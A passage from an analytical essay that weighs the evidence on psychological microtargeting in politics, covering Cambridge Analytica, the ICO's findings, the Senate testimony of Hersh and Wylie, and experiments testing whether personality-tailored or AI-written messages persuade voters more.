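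The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky raises a related worry about "microtargeted manipulation" in slides published by CWI, a Dutch research institute. He cites a report that Facebook could identify moments when young people felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook did not dispute that the technology existed, but said it had never offered it to advertisers.

Matz told Cox that someone who knows what terrifies you can play on it "even without your being aware of it". She told Harbinger that people have always tried to influence one another, but that online influence now runs mostly one way, from large companies to individuals.

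In 2018 Matz called for transparency in political advertising, which would meet part of the objection. If platforms published every political ad and its intended audience, journalists and rival campaigns could compare the versions and challenge them, even if few voters ever looked. A label naming only the sponsor would do much less, because it would not tell readers that the campaign chose the ad to suit their personality. Matz has since suggested to Cox that Facebook could let people see what someone quite different sees, such as a fifty-year-old Republican farmer in Ohio. She expected few people to use the option often and worried that it might provoke disgust instead of empathy.

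She has become more sceptical of remedies that depend on individuals. In *Rethinking privacy in the age of psychological targeting*, published by LSE Business Review in November 2019, she, Kosinski and Ruth Appel, a doctoral student at Stanford, argued that asking users to agree to terms and conditions no longer protected them, since most people cannot tell what their data might reveal. They cited a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which only 37 percent of social media users found it acceptable for platforms to use their data to target political messages, against 75 percent for recommending events. They mentioned a complete ban on psychological targeting in political campaigns as one possible remedy, which is in some tension with an essay from the year before on how the technique could save politics.

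By February 2025 Matz was calling it "an impossible burden" to expect people to manage their own data. She told Coaching for Leaders, a management podcast, that she had changed her mind about this, partly from watching herself. She had thought about privacy almost every day for more than a decade, but she still clicked "yes" to cookies because she had no time to do otherwise. She now wanted regulators and business leaders to act, above all by limiting how much data companies collect. Her preferred method is federated learning, in which a company sends its model to the user's phone to learn from the data there, and only the improved model goes back. "Data is permanent and leadership isn't", she told Kawasaki. A company that people trust may later change its chief executive, and the new one cannot misuse data that the company never collected.

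Strict limits on collection would have kept Kogan from getting the data of his users' friends, but they would do less for voters who do not know that a message has been tailored to them. A model running on a voter's own phone could still predict that she was anxious and show her Nix's ad with the burglar instead of the one with the sunset, without any of her data leaving the device. Transparency about political ads, which Matz proposed in 2018, would do more to let her or anyone else respond to the ad.

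## Evidence from Cambridge Analytica's record and from political experiments

Matz's view of the 2016 election depends on the assumptions that Cambridge Analytica used psychological targeting in Trump's campaign and that the technique influences voters as well as shoppers. Her advertising studies could not test either assumption, but regulators and witnesses have provided evidence on the first, and experiments with political messages on the second.

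### The Cruz and Trump campaigns

There is more evidence that the firm used psychographics for Ted Cruz, its client in the Republican primaries, than for Trump. In May 2018, Eitan Hersh, a political scientist at Tufts University, described Nix's account of the Cruz work to a US Senate committee. According to *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* (Hersh, 2018), the firm began with people who were likely to vote but whose choice of candidate it could not predict. It used models to rate them as very low in neuroticism, quite low in openness and slightly conscientious. It then picked out those who probably cared about gun rights and concluded that they needed a message on guns suited to that personality.

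Cambridge Analytica did not always deliver what it sold. Morris (2018), in *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Quite What It Claimed to Be*, relayed a Mother Jones report that the firm had promised Cruz's campaign a powerful targeting tool, Ripon, that did not exist. The firm also proved inept at television advertising for Ben Carson, another Republican candidate, whose staff wondered whether it was a sham. However, the firm may have sold Cruz a product that its contractor was still developing. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020) reported at the close of its investigation that a Canadian contractor, AggregateIQ, had built campaign software called Ripon for the 2014 midterm elections and worked on something similar during the primaries.

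Morris recalled that the firm's executives had admitted to The New York Times, a year before the scandal, that they had not used psychographics in Trump's campaign. The admission carries some weight because the firm sold psychographics and was giving up credit for its most famous success. But the Swiss article had already made the method look sinister, so the executives also had a reason to play down its use.

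As Hersh pointed out, neither Trump's victory nor Cruz's growing name recognition in Iowa is evidence that Cambridge Analytica was effective. The firm could have tested its methods with experiments, but Hersh knew of none that it had published.

### The Information Commissioner's findings

The ICO, which enforces data protection law, began its investigation in 2017. Its staff examined 42 computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents to reconstruct how the firm had processed voters' data. Elizabeth Denham, the commissioner, sent the results to a parliamentary committee on 2 October 2020.

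Denham found that the firm's methods were mostly standard. Its analysts tried ready-made algorithms from free software libraries and kept whichever predicted best. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

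The firm claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. In September 2015 the firm had about 500 consumer data points on each of 160 million people, but psychographic data on only 30 million, with ten data points each. A year later Nix claimed that the firm had profiled every American adult, which would have required adding about 200 million people in that year.

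Denham was less certain about how campaigns had used Kogan's data. She suspected that some of it, or models built from it, had played a part in the 2016 presidential election, but she could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign had used the data. She also found signs that the firm had applied similar models, based partly on predicted personality, to data from the Republican National Committee. The firm may therefore have used personality scores in its Republican work, despite the executives' denial, but nobody has shown that the scores determined which voters saw which Trump ads.

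The findings on Brexit are firmer. The data that Kogan supplied to the firm covered American voters, so the firm could not have used it in the referendum. The firm did a little work for Leave.EU, one of the campaigns to leave, on membership data from the UK Independence Party, but the work went no further. AggregateIQ placed Facebook ads for Vote Leave, the main Leave campaign. It targeted them using Vote Leave's own data and Facebook's standard tools, including one that finds users who resemble the people on a list, which is not psychological targeting. Matz said her conclusion held only if the firm had used psychological targeting, and the evidence is against that in the case of Brexit.

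According to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), pro-Brexit figures misrepresented Denham's letter as clearing everyone of wrongdoing, when it was a limited reply to a committee's questions. The objection is fair, since the ICO had fined Vote Leave £40,000 and Leave.EU £15,000, and several senior figures had refused to be interviewed. Denham was also enforcing data protection law, so she did not investigate whether any ad had changed a vote.

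### Two witnesses before the Senate

Hersh thought it unlikely that the firm had manipulated voters in a way that affected the election. His first reason was that campaigns already know most of what they need from public records, such as party registration, age and past turnout. Other data often add little, even when they relate to politics. Boat owners, for example, lean Republican, but a campaign that knows a voter is a 55-year-old white man in a wealthy, Republican-leaning seaside town can guess his party without knowing whether he owns a boat. A personality score is worth buying only if it improves on such guesses.

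His second reason was error. Campaign models that predict whether a voter is black or Hispanic are wrong 25 to 30 percent of the time, and he expected predictions of personality from Likes to be much worse. Mistakes are costly, because Hersh and a colleague had found in experiments that voters penalise candidates who send them messages meant for somebody else. Suppose that an ad wins over 3 of every 1,000 people it suits and puts off 4 of every 1,000 it does not. If the campaign misjudges 30 percent of its audience, the net result for every 1,000 people it reaches is:

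(0.70 × 3) − (0.30 × 4) = 0.9 votes gained

If it misjudges 45 percent, the result is:

(0.55 × 3) − (0.45 × 4) = 0.15 votes lost

Hersh's third reason was that persuading voters is much harder than mobilising existing supporters to vote. The effect of a message fades quickly, and someone who is persuadable today may not be tomorrow. Nix's "persuadable" voters were people whose preference the firm could not predict, but many of them may have made up their minds long before. The secret ballot also prevents a campaign from learning whom it has persuaded.

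Hersh stressed that his scepticism came with "a high degree of uncertainty", and conceded that Facebook data could help campaigns find their supporters in states that do not register voters by party. He was least certain about attempts to keep people from voting. When senators asked whether these would have worked, he replied, "I don't think we know the answer" (Mcneil, 2018, *Did Cambridge Analytica sway the election?*). The experiments he knew of had all tried to raise turnout, and he thought it might be easier to talk people out of voting than into it.

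Christopher Wylie, who testified at the same hearing, alleged that the firm had offered this service. *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Wylie, 2018) describes an effort to find people's "mental and emotional vulnerabilities" and bring out traits such as neuroticism, paranoia and racial bias. Wylie said he had seen internal documents about "voter disengagement" in the United States, and understood that the targets were African Americans.

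Wylie was the firm's director of research until late 2014, so he is a good witness to what it wanted to build. But he left two years before the election, took no part in the disengagement projects and never worked directly on its American campaigns. To show that profiling works, he cited peer-reviewed research, including work in PNAS, the journal that published Matz's advertising experiments. Such research can make the firm's plans look more feasible, but it doesn't show that they succeeded. In an interview quoted in Truthdig's *Cambridge Analytica Whistleblower*, Wylie said the firm "probably played a part" in Trump's victory but that he could not say what the defining factor was. Matz expressed a similar view in 2025, and neither of them had measurements to support it.

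### Choosing ads to suit the voter

In 2022, Ben Tappin and colleagues carried out the most extensive early test of targeted political ads. According to MIT News, they first assigned more than 23,000 people to watch one of many video ads for an immigration bill or a universal basic income, or to read only basic information. They used the responses to train a model to predict which ad would work best on whom. They then showed some of another 5,000 people the ad the model chose for them, and others either the best ad overall or one picked at random.

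The chosen ads were up to 70 percent more effective than the best single ad, a comparison missing from Matz's 2017 paper. If the best single ad raised support for a policy by 2 percentage points, a targeted one would raise it by up to 3.4. But the model did just as well with one fact about a person, such as party, as with up to four, and the benefit differed considerably between the two policies.

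Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested personality directly. They took ten real political ads from Facebook in Britain and used a language model to score how much each would appeal to people high in openness. Two groups, of 440 and 804 people, rated how persuasive the ads were on a five-point scale and completed an openness questionnaire. The researchers then calculated how badly each ad suited each person:

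mismatch = | person's openness − ad's openness |

Both scores are measured in standard deviations from the average. Each extra standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by about 0.07 points in the first group and 0.08 in the second. The researchers also had AI models rewrite ads for people high and low in openness. With ChatGPT the effect fell to 0.03, and with the older GPT-3 it was 0.01 and not statistically significant.

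Simchon and colleagues called these effects small but calculated that tailoring would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. That is nearly nine times the proportion of voters who would have had to switch for Trump to lose the election. But they counted people as persuaded if they gave an ad more than the middle rating, which is very different from changing their vote. The paper also lists Vote Leave among Cambridge Analytica's campaigns, although the ICO had found otherwise more than three years earlier.

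*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three further British studies, with 666, 432 and 669 participants. They confirmed that people rate political ads as more persuasive when the ads suit their level of openness. The researchers also put a pop-up warning over some of the matched ads, but it made no meaningful difference. This suggests that labels may not do much to protect voters.

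These participants had filled in personality questionnaires, but a campaign would usually have to estimate personality from digital footprints. Perla and colleagues examined both stages of psychological targeting in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier research) published online in October 2025. Across 41 studies, digital footprints predicted only about 5 percent of the variation in personality, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Earlier pooled estimates were well above that, at 0.29 to 0.40. Messages tailored to personality had negligible effects on behaviour, and after the researchers adjusted for flaws in the studies, the combined effect of the two stages approached zero.

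A rough calculation shows why the combined effect is so weak. Simchon and colleagues cite a large review that put the average effect of matching messages to people at a correlation of 0.17. If an advertiser who knew everyone's personality could achieve that, one relying on estimates that correlate at 0.22 with actual personality would achieve only about 0.17 × 0.22, or 0.04. Perla and colleagues studied consumers rather than voters, so their result counts most directly against the commercial claims for psychological targeting, but a political campaign that starts from digital footprints faces the same problem.

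### Messages written by AI

Matz turned to AI because it could write a different message for each kind of person, which had previously taken a lot of human work. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues reported seven experiments with 1,788 participants. Most of the messages advertised iPhones, Nike shoes or a weekend in Rome, or encouraged exercise. The political ones were speeches for climate action, which 708 participants read across three experiments.

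In the first study, 192 people divided 100 points among five speeches, each of which appealed to a different moral value. People who valued loyalty, fairness or authority more gave more points to the matching speech, but those who valued purity or care more did not. In the second study, 196 people rated the speeches one at a time and said how much of $100 they would give to the politician. More liberal participants favoured the speeches about care and fairness, but a difference of one standard deviation in ideology corresponded to a difference of only about $2 in what they would give. In the third study, 320 people each read one speech, about either fairness or loyalty. They rated it more highly when it suited their ideology, but the effect on donations was not significant.

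None of the speeches was tailored to the Big Five, so these experiments did not test the kind of personality targeting that Cambridge Analytica advertised. They also compared speeches written for different values with one another, not with a good general speech. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared tailored messages with general ones in a study of 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four issues. Some messages used up to nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party, while others used false facts about the reader or none. A control group read no message. The table gives the increase in support over the control group in percentage points.

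| Position argued for | Tailored | Untailored | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against stronger digital privacy rights | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| On sanctions against China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| On support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| On renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

Tailoring brought no clear advantage. The average difference between tailored and untailored messages could be due to chance, and on China and NATO the untailored messages did significantly better. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader did not help either.

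Jacob Teeny, a marketing researcher at Northwestern University, and Matz replied in a letter, arguing in its title that the question was "When" AI could improve personalised persuasion, not "If". They thought that GPT-4 had not tailored its messages enough, and that "simple sociodemographics" were a poor substitute for rich psychological characteristics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their experiment did not rule out a benefit from tailoring. But they found the objection to sociodemographics puzzling, since party, race and age strongly shape political views and campaigns can actually obtain this information.

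Hackenburg and Margetts have the stronger argument here. Two of Matz's three political experiments matched speeches to people's political ideology, which was also one of the characteristics GPT-4 could use in Hackenburg and Margetts's study. Teeny and Matz are right that tailoring may work only in certain conditions, and *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a 2026 article, offers a framework for classifying studies by choices such as what personal information they use. But asking when tailoring works is useful only if it leads to predictions that could turn out to be wrong, because otherwise any negative result can be attributed to the wrong conditions.

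The newer experiments are mostly unfavourable to tailoring. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) or on politics in the classroom (1,819). Its messages generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Messages that drew on the participant's background and views were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones, although the experiments could have detected a difference of about 2 points.

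The best recent evidence for tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated a human or GPT-4. Some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and party. Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81 percent higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than those who debated a human without it. That figure combines the effect of the AI with the effect of tailoring. For GPT-4 without the information, the odds were 22 percent higher than for the human, so tailoring itself raised the odds by about 49 percent (1.81 ÷ 1.22), a difference that only just reached statistical significance. On the topics where opinions were strongest, even GPT-4 with this information had no significant advantage over a human.

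This success came from the kind of simple facts that Teeny and Matz had considered inadequate. Conversation may not explain it, because Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-4 converse with participants using information about their background, and it persuaded them no better than a generic message. A later study by Hackenburg and others makes a large benefit from tailoring look less likely. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that, in that study, personalisation mattered little compared with the AI model's size, training and rhetorical instructions.

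Tailoring can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), AI-written appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse in both. Hersh had warned campaigns about the same risk.

### Stated attitudes and votes

Most of these researchers measured what people thought of a message or a policy. Argyle and colleagues also asked whether participants would vote for a candidate who shared the message's position, though they did not measure actual votes. The messages generally increased participants' stated willingness to vote for such a candidate, but tailoring again made no clear difference.

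A large study from April 2026 shows that attitudes can be a misleading guide to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 people. The conversations raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds, but it was the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign.

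The researchers did not test tailoring, but they listed it as one of the techniques for which studies of attitudes may misjudge the effect on behaviour. Tailoring might move people to act without changing their opinions, or the reverse. Their results also support Hersh's distinction between persuasion and mobilisation, because attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If psychological targeting mattered in 2016, it may have affected who turned out rather than which candidate they preferred.

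Turnout is also easier to study, since American public records show who voted but not for whom. Simchon and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Katherine Haenschen, which found that microtargeted Facebook ads about a prominent issue could raise turnout in close contests. Those ads were matched to issues rather than personalities, and they encouraged people to vote. Wylie's allegation was about discouraging people from voting, an effect Hersh said nobody had tested.
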